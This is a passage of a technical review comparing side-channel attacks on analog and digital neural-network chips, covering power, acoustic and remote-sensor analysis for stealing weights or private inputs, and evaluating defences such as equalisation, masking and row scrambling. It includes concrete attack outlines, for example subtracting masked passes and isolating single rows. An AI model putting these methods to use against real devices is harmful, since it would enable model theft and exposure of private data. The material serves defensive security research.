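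Predicting bit flips does not work on the analog array itself, which has no register and no running total, but it could work one stage later. After the ADCs, digital adders accumulate the column results in registers, which leak in the same way as those of a GPU. *Kraken*'s trick of setting the other inputs to zero corresponds to driving one row of the crossbar at a time. Each register then holds a number that depends on a single weight, as long as the ADC can detect the current of one cell. If several ADCs run at once, the attacker would have to separate the leakage of several registers, but *Kraken* suggests that such parallel activity does not always prevent an attack.

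An attacker could also combine several moments in one trace, as *Kraken* does, because an analog chip likewise reuses a convolutional layer's weights at every window position.

*TPUXtract*'s approach would be less convenient on an analog chip, because loading a test network means reprogramming memory cells, often with repeated checks of each cell's conductance. Doing this thousands of times per layer would be slow, and flash cells can be rewritten only a limited number of times. The attacker could reduce the work by first using timing to rule out most configurations.

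An attack from a metre away looks unlikely for the array. For a given current, the strength of the radio waves a small loop emits grows with the square of the frequency. At 50 MHz, the waves would be about 2,600 times weaker than at the desktop GPU's 2,565 MHz. At 500 MHz, they would be 26 times weaker, so an antenna would be more likely to pick up the tile's digital logic than the array.

### How a power supply makes sound

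A voltage regulator on the circuit board supplies the chip by switching current through a coil, often hundreds of thousands of times per second. The current's magnetic field pushes on the windings, and the coil's core changes length slightly as its magnetisation changes. Ceramic capacitors expand and contract with the voltage across them. They are fixed firmly to the circuit board, so it vibrates with them and emits sound.

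The regulator's switching is usually too fast to hear. But if the chip's workload rises and falls a thousand times per second, the forces in the regulator do too, producing an audible tone. A microphone therefore picks up a slowed and distorted version of the total supply current, with no information about where on the chip the current went.

Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2013) that such sounds can reveal an encryption key. They recovered 4,096-bit keys from laptops within an hour, with a mobile phone next to the computer or a more sensitive microphone four metres away. The attacker sends the laptop specially chosen messages to decrypt, each of which tests one bit of a secret number. Depending on that bit, the processor repeats one of two slightly different multiplications many times. The repetition stretches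 the bit's effect from well under a microsecond to a large fraction of a second, so a microphone can record the change in tone.

The search of research papers found no acoustic attack on analog or digital neural network hardware. Despite its title, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* uses a magnetic sensor, not a microphone.

### What a microphone could learn

A signal with a bandwidth of 20 kHz contains at most 40,000 independent samples per second, or one every 25 microseconds. The array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured processes 200 million input bits per second, so each sample would cover 5,000 array steps.

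The array takes about two milliseconds to compute the first layer of a network that processes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The microphone records 80 samples in that time, each combining 625 window positions, or almost three rows of the image. At best, the attacker would learn roughly how the image's brightness changes from top to bottom.

Even this profile would be distorted, because a sound sample adds all eight bits of an input equally, whereas the power attack weighted each bit by its place value. A pixel of brightness 128 (10000000 in binary) contributes a single 1, while a slightly darker pixel of 127 (01111111) contributes seven.

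Information theory sets a limit on any cleverer method. If the sound has 100 times the power of the noise, a 20 kHz channel can carry at most

$$20{,}000 \times \log_2(1 + 100) \approx 133{,}000\ \text{bits per second}$$

In two milliseconds that is about 270 bits, while the uncompressed image has about 400,000.

Timing is a more realistic target, though only for long computations. In the LeNet that Wang and colleagues simulated, the first layer's 784 operations take 125 microseconds, or five microphone samples. The second layer takes 16 microseconds and each fully connected layer less than one, so a microphone could not distinguish any of these later layers. An attacker might still learn when and how often a device runs its network, and perhaps which of several large networks it is running. An ultrasonic microphone with a bandwidth of 200 kHz would provide ten times as many samples, still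 far too few to follow single array steps.

To learn about weights, the attacker would have to slow the signal down, as Genkin and colleagues did. For example, the attacker could repeatedly drive one row of a crossbar for half a millisecond and then leave it off for half a millisecond. The regulator would then produce a 1 kHz tone whose strength depends on that row's conductance.

The tone would be very faint. A row of 128 cells with an average conductance of 50 microsiemens each dissipates about 0.26 milliwatts at 0.2 V. On a chip that draws one watt, the tone would be about 72 decibels weaker than the one from switching the whole chip on and off. Listening to a single frequency for 100 seconds lowers the noise by about 63 decibels compared with the full 20 kHz band, so the measurement is not obviously impossible in a quiet room. Measuring all 128 rows of one crossbar would take about three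 and a half hours and give one number per row instead of individual weights. The attacker would also need direct control of the array's inputs, because each repetition through a normal interface also runs the rest of the network.

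## Whether analog networks leak more than digital ones

Sapui argues that analog arrays are especially vulnerable to power analysis. *Make it Darker* (Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues, 2026) instead calls digital in-memory chips for binary networks "more susceptible" because binary operations produce distinct switching patterns. Neither side measured both kinds of chip.

A fair test would run the same network on an analog and a digital chip, give the attacker the same access to both, and use the best known attack on each. Pal and colleagues came closest by simulating analog and digital versions of flexible classifiers, but they used a different attack on each and did not show that either was the best available. The comparison therefore has to rely on separate experiments, and most of those on digital hardware target the weights.

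### Why weights are harder to recover than keys

Many attacks on neural networks treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tests this approach on simulated digital networks, where the attacker sees exactly how many bits flip in the running total after each multiplication. Under the same ideal conditions, correlation power analysis (CPA) recovers the full key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. For a small eight-layer image-recognition network, it still gets some weights wrong with 150,000 traces.

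One reason is that ciphers scramble their data. A small change in the key changes many bits of a later result, so a wrong guess leads to a very different predicted power consumption. A network layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong total, and rounding can remove the difference. The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose spacing grows with their size, from about 0.00006 near 0.1 to 0.0078 between 8 and 16. If the running total is about 8 and the next input is 1, about 128 neighbouring weights near 0.1 give the same new total. Other inputs can give different totals for some of these weights, but towards the end of a long sum, the correct weight and its neighbour give the same total for almost every input.

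Networks also discard information as they work, because later layers keep mainly what matters for the classification and ReLU turns many values into zeros. CPA needs varied inputs to tell guesses apart, so deeper layers take more traces. In the 11-layer network VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Realistic photographs worked better as inputs than random pixels, probably because they kept the values in deeper layers more varied.

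An attacker needs far fewer traces to build a working copy of the network than to recover every weight exactly. The table shows how many noise-free traces it took to match the original network's accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

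VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. The unsuccessful attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor, which would cost more than 5,000 dollars to rent. An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep them and retrain the rest, which takes fewer labelled images than training a whole network.

### How errors spread from layer to layer

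The attacker calculates the inputs to the second layer using the weights recovered from the first, so errors in those weights can make later guesses wrong.

Without noise, many of these errors disappear. In one test, the researchers changed a single weight by the smallest possible amount. In more than 80 per cent of cases, rounding made the running total match the correct one after a few more additions. ReLU also removes an error when the correct and wrong values are both negative, because it turns both into zero. Convolutional layers make errors more common again, because each output combines many inputs.

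The results change under realistic noise. The researchers estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* measurements by finding the level at which their simulation had a similar success rate. The noise's standard deviation is about 50 times the largest possible signal, which is 16 bit flips. The first row of the table shows the simulation that gave this estimate, and the second shows a later test at the same noise level. Both used 12.24 million traces.

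| Test | First-layer weights recovered | Second-layer weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with the correct earlier values supplied | 86% | 76% |
| Trained weights, using the attacker's own earlier results | 34% | 1.7% |

In the second test, the attacker recovered about 5 of the 288 weights in the second layer. Error propagation explains only part of this result, because the weights and input pictures also differed between the two tests.

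Some of these difficulties are smaller on an analog chip. An attacker has to choose among only 16 values for a 16-level cell, compared with about 35,000 candidates for each weight in *BarraCUDA*. The tile also rounds only once, in the ADC, instead of after every addition. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* suggests that networks with integer arithmetic may be easier to attack, but doesn't test this. However, a coarse ADC can give the same output for several neighbouring cell levels.

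The problem of depth probably applies to analog networks too. In Sapui's simulation of three analog layers, the estimated number of traces for the array phase nearly doubled with each layer, and the number for VGG-11 grew at a similar rate. Analog chips also add a difficulty because their results vary slightly from run to run. Even with a perfect copy of the first layer, an attacker could not predict the second layer's inputs exactly, as they could on a digital chip.

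### An exact weight from 171 traces

Recovering a weight is much easier when the attacker can isolate one multiplication. In one measured attack on a microcontroller, *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight from an Arm Cortex-M4, a common small processor. The power measurements came from a ChipWhisperer-Lite, an inexpensive board made for side-channel research.

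The researchers ran a profiled attack on a network with four layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Their target was the first weight in the first layer that has weights. They recorded 50,000 traces while the device ran 500 networks with random weights. Because they knew the target weight each time, they could learn how the power depends on the number of 1 bits in the product of weight and input. They then fixed the weight at 1.43 and treated it as unknown.

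The attack first tries 40,001 values between −2 and 2 and keeps the six best. It searches more finely around each of these, then tests 22,550 exact 32-bit numbers related to the best result. It found every bit of the weight in 99 per cent of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

The strongest wrong guesses were the true weight divided by a power of two, such as a half or a quarter of it. In floating-point format, these numbers differ from the true weight only in the exponent, so their products have almost the same number of ones. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes the same ambiguity and predicts that noise will make it very hard to resolve, but a few hundred traces were enough to resolve it on this microcontroller.

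The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers profiled and attacked the same board, and the device signalled when each computation began. All the trials used one weight value and drew on the same 5,000 traces. The processor also performed the multiplication in software, as a series of simpler instructions. The attack uses five moments, spread over about 55 clock cycles, that all relate to a single product. In an analog array, thousands of products share one 20-nanosecond step, so the result is weak evidence of how many traces an attack on an analog chip would need.

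### Digital arrays whose weights stay in place

Digital in-memory computing is a closer comparison because it also stores the weights in the array that multiplies them. However, it adds the products with digital logic, so it needs no ADCs. In *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* (2024), Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues at Delft University of Technology simulated what they believed was the first attack on such a design.

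The attack targets a column of 4-bit weights connected to an adder tree, a circuit that adds numbers in pairs until one total remains. The attacker activates one row at a time so that only one weight reaches the adders. The power consumption reveals how many ones that weight contains, so the attacker can sort the weights into five groups, from no ones to four. A weight with no ones must be 0, and a weight with four must be 15.

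The attacker separates the weights within a group by activating a second row whose weight is already known. The adders then process the sum of the known and unknown weights. Unknown weights with the same number of ones can produce sums with different numbers of ones, as the table shows for the weights with three ones and a known weight of 1.

| Unknown weight | Ones | Sum with the known weight | Ones |
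|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (0111) | 3 | 8 (1000) | 1 |
| 11 (1011) | 3 | 12 (1100) | 2 |
| 13 (1101) | 3 | 14 (1110) | 3 |
| 14 (1110) | 3 | 15 (1111) | 4 |

The attack recovered all the weights, but in a simulation that had no noise and covered only a small part of a chip. The simulation is based on a design with 64 such units, each with its own adder tree. If the units share their inputs, as the columns of a crossbar do, activating one row would switch on 64 weights at once.

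The same technique could help an attacker who measures leakage from an analog chip's ADCs. Sapui and Tahoori's correlation power analysis (CPA) cannot distinguish a weight of 3 (011) from a weight of 6 (110), because both have two ones in binary. If the attacker also drives a row with a known weight of 1, the column results become 4 (100) and 7 (111), which have one and three ones.

Two years later, the Delft group measured a different design on real hardware. *Make it Darker* describes an array for binary networks that stores 128 one-bit weights per column in eight memory banks. It has a counter that receives the results one after another, instead of an adder tree. Mir and colleagues built this counting circuit on an FPGA without the memory array. Taking four weights at a time, they predicted how each of the 16 possible combinations would change the counter. The correct combination stood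 out after 4,500 traces.

The digital chip's counter makes the attack easier because it handles each weight's result at a separate moment, which an analog array does not do. But in both kinds of chip, attacks on weights succeed mainly at the circuits that process the results after multiplication (adders, counters or ADCs).

The group's later paper, *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026), reports further successful attacks on an unprotected digital design.

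### Attacks without physical access

Most of the measured attacks need someone next to the device, but a sensor inside a shared FPGA can replace the oscilloscope. The sensor sends a clock pulse through a chain of buffers and counts how many buffers the pulse passes in half a clock cycle. When another customer's circuit makes the shared supply voltage dip, the buffers slow down and the count falls.

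In 2022, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, used this method on a network whose weights are all +1 or −1. They knew the inputs and predicted the bit flips in the running total for each of the eight possible combinations of the first three weights. The attack needed 25,000 traces from the remote sensor, 62.5 times the 400 it needed from an oscilloscope, which requires physical access. Both attacks used the same hardware and target, so this is a matched comparison of the two kinds of access.

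The absolute numbers are less informative because the researchers put 256 copies of the target circuit on the chip to strengthen the signal. A single copy's signal could be 256 times weaker. The number of traces needed grows with the square of that factor, so the remote attack could need about 1.6 billion traces. The researchers also started the sensor and the target circuit at the same moment, while a real attacker would have to find the computation in the recording.

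On some devices, the attacker doesn't have to build a sensor, because many microcontrollers contain an ADC for reading temperatures, sound and other signals, and noise from the processor can reach it through the shared supply. Gnad, Krautter and Tahoori showed in *Leaky Noise* (2019) that this noise can reveal what the processor is doing. They found leakage on three types of microcontroller from two manufacturers, in some cases with the ADC's input connected to ground, so that its readings contained only noise. On one microcontroller, they recovered a complete AES key from ADC readings. A program with permission to read a sensor could carry out such an attack, and so could a visitor to a website where the device publishes its raw readings. The experiments did not include a neural network.

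Analog neural network chips also combine analog and digital circuits, but nobody appears to have tested either method on them. The arrays sold today are fixed, so customers cannot build sensors in them. An attacker might instead use a reconfigurable chip on the same circuit board. Gnad and colleagues cite an attack in which an FPGA sensed another chip's activity through their shared power supply.

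An attacker could also use a general-purpose ADC on the same chip as the array. The fastest one in *Leaky Noise* took 980,000 samples per second. At that rate, about six window positions would pass between samples in the tile that Wang and colleagues modelled, so the attacker could at best obtain a coarse version of the input picture.

The ADCs inside the tiles are faster, and a chip can have thousands of them. If two programs could run networks on different tiles at the same time, one could look for disturbances that the other caused in its results. The ADCs might be too coarse for this, since an eight-bit ADC with a range of 0.9 V has steps of 3.5 millivolts, compared with 0.8 millivolts for a 12-bit ADC with a range of 3.3 V. But the attacker could choose inputs that put a column's signal close to the boundary between two ADC outputs, where even a small disturbance would sometimes change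 the result. The attack would require a chip that lets different users run networks at the same time and see the results before further processing, which is unlikely in a camera or drone that runs one company's network.

### Comparing analog and digital chips point by point

The digital hardware in these attacks also used the same weights in every run, so fixed weights do not distinguish analog chips from digital ones. Like analog chips, digital in-memory chips have the advantage of never moving weights between memory and processor.

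Whether a chip adds its products one after another or all at once matters more than whether it is analog or digital. Parallel designs mix many weights together, whether they use currents, charges or adder trees. Gupta and colleagues name parallel and pipelined execution as an obstacle, although they recovered layer settings from NVDLA with more than 95 per cent accuracy. An analog array should therefore be harder to attack than a microcontroller, but not necessarily harder than a parallel digital array.

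Low precision helps the attacker because it leaves fewer values to guess. Ashok (2024), in *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications*, notes that noise and mismatch limit the precision of analog in-memory chips but not of digital ones. However, designers often choose low precision for digital chips too, down to a single bit per weight. Low precision therefore makes analog chips easier to attack than GPUs that calculate with floating-point numbers, but not easier than the low-precision digital arrays they compete with.

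Noise in an analog array's computation makes the chip harder to attack, because the attacker has to average out that noise as well as the noise in the power measurement. A digital chip repeats a calculation exactly, which leaves only the measurement noise. The added protection may be small, since the array has to be accurate enough for the network to work. Permanent programming errors add no protection, because an attacker who measures the faulty values gets an accurate copy of the network on that chip.

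An attacker with physical access can measure the power draw of either kind of chip by putting a shunt in its supply line. Remote attacks on weights have so far worked only on digital hardware. Even on digital hardware, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* warns that the power readings a processor provides to software may be too coarse for recovering weights.

The evidence is also much more mature for digital hardware, as a comparison of attacks on weights shows.

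| Hardware | Source | Evidence | Traces | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog RRAM tile | Sapui and Tahoori | Simulated | 7,000 | Stored weights, through the ADCs |
| Digital in-memory counter | Mir and colleagues | Measured on an FPGA | 4,500 | Binary weights, four at a time |
| Digital binary network | Dubey and colleagues | Measured on an FPGA | 400 | Three binary weights |
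| Microcontroller | Fillo and colleagues | Measured | 171, after 50,000 for profiling | One 32-bit weight |
| GPU | Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Measured with an electromagnetic probe | Up to 20 million | Weights from the first two layers |

The number of traces needed to attack digital hardware varies by a factor of more than 100,000, and the one analog figure, 7,000, falls well within that range. Whether a chip is analog or digital is therefore a poor guide to how hard its weights are to steal. The analog figure also comes from a simulation whose noise was a tenth of the signal, while the estimated noise in *BarraCUDA* was many times larger than the signal. An attack on a real analog chip could need far more traces than the simulation did.

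Researchers have measured leakage of private inputs from both analog and digital hardware. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues recovered a brain scan from an analog array without a profile or a trained generator, whereas the attack on Google's Edge TPU used both. The analog array may reveal its input more directly, or it may have been easier to attack because it was small and had two separate supply lines, while the Edge TPU is a complete commercial chip. Running the same scan through a digital array of similar size, with shunts in the same places, would help decide between these explanations.

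## Defences and the tests they have passed

A defence can make the supply current the same for all data, hide its informative part with delays or random extra power, or randomise the data before the array processes them. The protected ADCs described earlier are manufactured chips, but all the tests of defences for analog neural networks appear to be simulations.

### Equalising the current

A comparator in an ADC decides which of two voltages is higher, and its power draw depends on those voltages. Sapui and Tahoori add a second comparator beside each one and swap its inputs, so that when one draws more, the other draws less. Doubling only the comparators raises power consumption by 50.25 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for duplicating the whole design. In their simulation, CPA failed and the leakage test detected no leakage after a million traces, whereas the unprotected ADCs leaked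 within 7,000.

The attacker failed with 143 times as many traces, so the correlation fell to less than about a twelfth of its earlier value. A manufactured chip may do worse because two comparators are never exactly alike. If the second comparator cancelled 95 per cent of the signal, the attack would need 400 times as many traces, or 2.8 million. Such a chip would pass a test with a million traces, but an attacker who recorded 1,000 traces per second could break it in 47 minutes.

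The comparison also has a flaw, because in the version Sapui reports in the thesis, the unprotected test activates 16 rows and the protected test only eight. Fewer active rows give a smaller range of column results, so some of the improvement may not come from the comparators.

Balancing the comparator with a second one removes only part of the leakage from a successive-approximation ADC, because it does not change how much energy the capacitor bank uses. Wang and colleagues state that the bank uses most of the converter's energy, and that the amount depends on the output.

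Goudzwaard evaluated two defensive circuits for oscillator-based ADCs. One flattens the supply current, which Goudzwaard reports protects the ADC but uses much more energy. In the earlier oscillator example, a column at 0.2 V ran at 200 MHz and one at 0.9 V would run at 550 MHz. A circuit that can only add current has to hold the total at the level of the fastest column, so the 0.2 V column would use 2.75 times as much energy.

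Goudzwaard's other circuit imitates the current that the ADC draws for different results. It relies on a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose behaviour varies from chip to chip because of random manufacturing differences. This uses much less energy than flattening, though Goudzwaard still considers the amount significant. The variation should make a profile built on one chip less useful on another. If the imitation stays the same over time, however, an attacker could build the profile on the target itself.

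None of these circuits changes the array's current, from which an attacker can recover an input image. In a simulation of AES encryption, Sapui equalised an array's current by adding a second array that stores the inverse of every bit. Each operation then activates 16 cells in the high-resistance state and 16 in the low-resistance state, whatever the data. CPA did not find the key in a million traces, whereas it needed only about 211 against the unprotected RRAM design.

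A neural network crossbar could use a similar method if it stores signed weights in pairs of cells with one cell at minimum conductance. The row with the weights 3, −1 and 0 had a row sum of 46 microsiemens, and a row with −3, 1 and 0 has the same sum. The chip could store both rows and send the input bit to the first and the inverted bit to the second. Exactly one of them would then be on in every step, so the array current would depend neither on the input nor on how the weights differ between rows. For an input bit $x$, the first column would give

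$$3x - 3(1-x) = 6x - 3$$

and the digital logic would add 3 and halve the result.

This arrangement doubles the number of cells and at least doubles the array's energy if no more than half of the input bits are ones. Programming errors would leave a small difference between the two rows. With 128 cells per row, an average of 10 microsiemens per cell and independent errors of one microsiemens, the row sums would typically differ by √256 = 16 microsiemens, or 1.25 per cent. That difference is probably too small to reveal a picture from a single trace. An attacker who can average traces would need about 6,400 times as many as without the defence. The ADCs would still need their own protection.

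### Delays, dummy work and false conversions

Wang and colleagues proposed several defences against their own attack on network architecture, but did not test them. A chip could hide the order and type of the layers by starting its tiles at scrambled times or running dummy tiles with random delays. Dummy input bits would lengthen convolutional layers and conceal the size of their output. Wang and colleagues note that these methods increase power consumption and computing time.

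Running every tile's ADCs for all 16 rounds would hide the number of columns, but it would require false conversions in partly filled tiles. In the simulated LeNet, each of the first layer's 784 runs per picture would take 16 rounds of conversions instead of three. Over all five layers, the number of rounds per input bit would almost quadruple, from 4,239 to 16,064. The increase would be smaller for a network that fills its tiles better.

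False conversions also have to vary in energy from picture to picture, as real ones do. If the ADC converts the same voltage in every false conversion, an attacker who compares traces of several pictures could tell them from the real ones by their constant energy.

Wang and colleagues propose hiding the kernel size by placing dummy conductances in unused columns. In LeNet's second layer, these would have to raise the lower tile's array power from about 17 to more than 42 per cent of the upper tile's. Half of the lower tile's columns are free, so filling them with cells about one and a half times as conductive as the average real cell would be enough. They point out that the method fails when a layer fills all the columns.

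Random delays can also make it harder to recover weights, because CPA compares the same moment in many traces. If a delay spreads an event evenly over ten possible moments, the correlation at each moment falls to a tenth, and the attacker needs 100 times as many traces. But the attacker may be able to realign the traces using a landmark such as the current surge at the start of each input step. Sapui proposes a random delay in the comparator circuit but gives no trace count for a neural network protected this way.

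Sapui reports results for a defence of the memory that compares a query with stored vectors. The defence combined staggered row activation, random starting voltages and small random changes to a reference level. With it in place, the attack recovered at most one of 32 bytes, down from 28. In a shorter test with eight bytes, the attack still recovered four, so some leakage remained.

To protect a private picture, a chip could process the window positions in random order. The attacker would still measure the brightness of each window but would not know its position. Overlapping windows have similar brightness, which gives the attacker a weak clue to their order. The circuit that generates the random order also has to be secure. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) found that the shuffling algorithm in an earlier defence for neural networks itself leaked information, and proposed a more resistant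 version.

### Random extra power

*ARMOR-IMC* combines protection against manufacturing faults with a defence against power analysis. The simulated network has three layers, recognises handwritten digits with 69 per cent accuracy and draws about 4.7 watts. The paper measures leakage as the standard deviation of average power across different inputs, which is 0.059 watts.

The framework first moves important weights from unreliable parts of the array to more reliable ones. *ARMOR-IMC* reports that this left the leakage unchanged. This is expected from circuit theory, because moving a weight together with its input does not change the total current.

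The second step adds a load that equalises the total power of every inference. It reduced the measured leakage by more than 96 per cent, but it requires the power needed for each input to be known in advance. The final design therefore draws a random extra 0.2 to 0.4 watts during each inference, which increases power consumption by 6.5 per cent.

The paper concludes that the random load makes correlation attacks harder, but it does not test this by running an attack. The effect is probably small, judging by the paper's own numbers. Values spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 watts have a standard deviation of 0.058 watts, about the same as the original variation between inputs. The total variance therefore roughly doubles, so an attacker who correlates average power with a prediction needs at most about twice as many traces.

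In one example, the readings for the digit 0 range from 4.79 to 4.97 watts and those for the digit 1 from 4.93 to 5.12 watts. The ranges overlap by only about 34 milliwatts. If the readings are spread evenly, about four in five still fall outside the overlap.

The defence would also do little against an attacker who records the power during an inference. It chooses one random value per inference, so if the load stays on throughout, the whole trace shifts up by the same amount. The attack by Wilhelmstätter and colleagues would remove this shift because it subtracts the weakest reading from all the others. Noise that changes from step to step would be harder to remove, although PowerGAN still restored recognisable scans at 20 per cent noise.

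Random noise inside the ADC gave similarly modest protection in Sapui's simulated tanh layer. It raised the median number of traces the attack needed for an eight-bit ADC from 430 to 690. After 1,000 traces, the attack still succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent without the noise.

### Masking the input

Masking splits a secret value into random parts, called shares, and processes them separately, so no single share reveals the secret. *MaskedNet* (2019) applied masking to a digital neural network on an FPGA. It splits each pixel into an 8-bit random number and the pixel minus that number, according to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021).

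An analog array is well suited to this in one respect, because it computes weighted sums, which are linear. The chip can process the input $x$ plus a random mask $r$, then process $r$ alone, and subtract the second result from the first:

$$\sum_i W_{ij}(x_i + r_i) - \sum_i W_{ij}\, r_i = \sum_i W_{ij}\, x_i$$

In the worked example, the inputs are 2 and 1, in units of 0.1 V. With random masks of 1 and 3, the array carries the following currents.

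| | Inputs | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input plus mask | 3 and 4 | 11 µA | 20 µA | 23 µA | 54 µA |
| Mask alone | 1 and 3 | 7 µA | 10 µA | 11 µA | 28 µA |
| Difference | 2 and 1 | 4 µA | 10 µA | 12 µA | 26 µA |

The column results are correct, but the last column of the table shows that an attacker can remove the mask completely. The supply current is also linear, so an attacker who records it in both passes can subtract one recording from the other, just as the chip subtracts its passes. The difference is 26 microamperes, the same total as without masking. The subtraction increases random measurement noise by a factor of only √2. The array current of a charge-domain chip has the same weakness if the capacitors start empty, because the charge it carries is also a weighted sum of the input bits.

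Digital masking avoids this problem when it combines the shares with XOR. A secret bit of 1 is split into shares that contain one 1 (1 and 0, or 0 and 1), and a secret bit of 0 into shares that contain none or two (0 and 0, or 1 and 1). The average number of 1s is one in both cases, so the attacker has to examine the spread of the measurements instead of their average, which takes more traces. An array that adds ordinary numbers cannot combine XOR shares.

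The chip could instead let the masked pixel wrap around at 256, so that every value is equally likely. It would then have to correct the result for each pixel that wrapped, which takes another weighted sum. If the array computed this sum, it would leak the picture again, because bright pixels wrap more often than dark ones.

A search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no analog neural network array with masking, built or simulated. The nearest example is Sapui's simulated memory for AES, which stores 16 masked copies of a look-up table and picks one at random for each operation. CPA failed even with a million traces. The method works for table look-ups and XOR, but not for weighted sums.

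Masking an array would also have drawbacks. The sum of two eight-bit numbers needs nine bits, so the two passes take 9 + 8 = 17 input steps instead of eight. Each pass adds its own analog error, which makes the error in the final result about 1.4 times as large. The chip also needs a new mask for every picture, or about 400,000 random bits for 224 by 224 pixels. If it used one mask for two pictures, an attacker could subtract one picture's readings from the other's and see how the pictures differ.

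The activation function adds another difficulty because it is not linear. Suppose a column result of −3 is split into the shares 5 and −8. ReLU should turn −3 into 0, but applying it to each share gives 5 and 0, which add to 5. The chip therefore needs digital circuits that apply the function without combining the shares.

Such circuits exist for digital hardware, but their overhead is high. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2022) report in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-channel Attacks* that masking a digital network multiplied the product of area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4. Their design withstood first-order attacks, which examine one value at a time, over millions of traces. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, masking slowed the network by a factor of about two to five. An analog chip would need these circuits only for the digital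 part of its work, so its total overhead could be lower.

Masking the input does not directly protect the weights either. The array still holds them unmasked, and an attacker who knows the picture can subtract one pass from the other to learn row sums. Masked inputs make single ADC results unpredictable, which hinders ordinary CPA, but an attacker who can read ADC outputs from single traces, as in the measured attacks on stand-alone ADCs, could subtract those outputs too.

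A designer could mask the weights by storing the weights plus random numbers in one array and the random numbers in another. The random numbers would have to change often, because otherwise an attacker could extract both arrays and subtract one from the other. But reprogramming the cells for every inference would be slow and would wear them out.

### Scrambling the stored weights

In *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) propose storing the rows of a crossbar in a secret order. A circuit in front of the array uses a key to send each input to the right row. Someone who reads the cells directly would get the weights in the wrong order.

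The circuit rearranges rows in groups of three, and Rahman and Burleson estimate about $2^{109}$ possible keys for a 128-by-128 array. This matches 42 groups with six possible orders each ($6^{42} \approx 2^{109}$). An attacker who knew the groups and could test each one separately would need at most 252 attempts.

In simulations of a 256 by 128 cell array at a 45 nm process, the circuit increased power by 9.8 per cent, delay by 5.5 per cent and the number of transistors by 2.34 per cent, and reduced column current by 8.8 per cent. The simulations did not include an attack on emissions, and they used arbitrary weights instead of a trained network.

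The permutation gives no protection against an attacker who measures supply current and controls the inputs. When the attacker activates one input, the circuit sends the signal to the correct row, so the attacker doesn't need to know which physical row that is. The current then reveals that input's row sum, and the ADC results depend on its weights, just as without the permutation.

Hiding the row order could help against an attacker who can locate signals within the array, for example by detecting light from single cells, but cannot control the inputs. An attacker who can do both could activate one input at a time, watch which row responds, and learn the order after 128 observations, however many keys there are. Rahman and Burleson also add columns with fixed patterns that identify the owner of a stolen design, which could help prove a theft but would not stop it.

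### What a convincing test needs

The most important missing evidence is a measurement of the same analog chip with its defence on and off. If an attack succeeds only with the defence off, the defence is probably what stops it. The protected MIT converter allowed this comparison. For neural networks, the array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues attacked would be a good place to start, because a working attack on it already exists.

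*A Threshold Implementation Based Neural Network Accelerator* describes a masked digital chip, made in a 28 nm process, that remained secure against power and electromagnetic attacks for more than two million traces. The protection increased the chip's area by 64 per cent and its energy use by a factor of 5.5.

A test should use an attacker who knows how the defence works and builds a profile while it is active. Otherwise, it may show only that an old attack no longer works, as with the MIT converter, where a stronger attack later weakened the protection. A suitable test of *ARMOR-IMC* would include an attacker who subtracts the random load from each trace, and a test of masking would include one who combines both passes.

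A defence needs separate tests for weights and inputs. To protect a private picture, it has to work against a single trace, even if a trained network analyses that trace. Protecting weights is a matter of withstanding as many traces as a thief with the device could record. At 1,000 traces per second, that would be 864 million in ten days, so the million-trace simulations by Sapui and Tahoori are useful for comparing designs but cannot show that a product is safe from a week-long attack.

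Accuracy, area and energy figures should come from the chip version that passed the attack test, since a designer can improve one at the expense of the others. The accuracy figure is more important for analog chips than for digital ones, because delays, extra loads and dummy cells can disturb the currents that carry the results. The FlexSpy simulations gave all three figures, but not the attack's success rate. Energy use may determine whether manufacturers adopt a defence. If an analog chip used a fifth as much energy as a digital competitor, a defence that increased its consumption 5.5 times would cancel the advantage.
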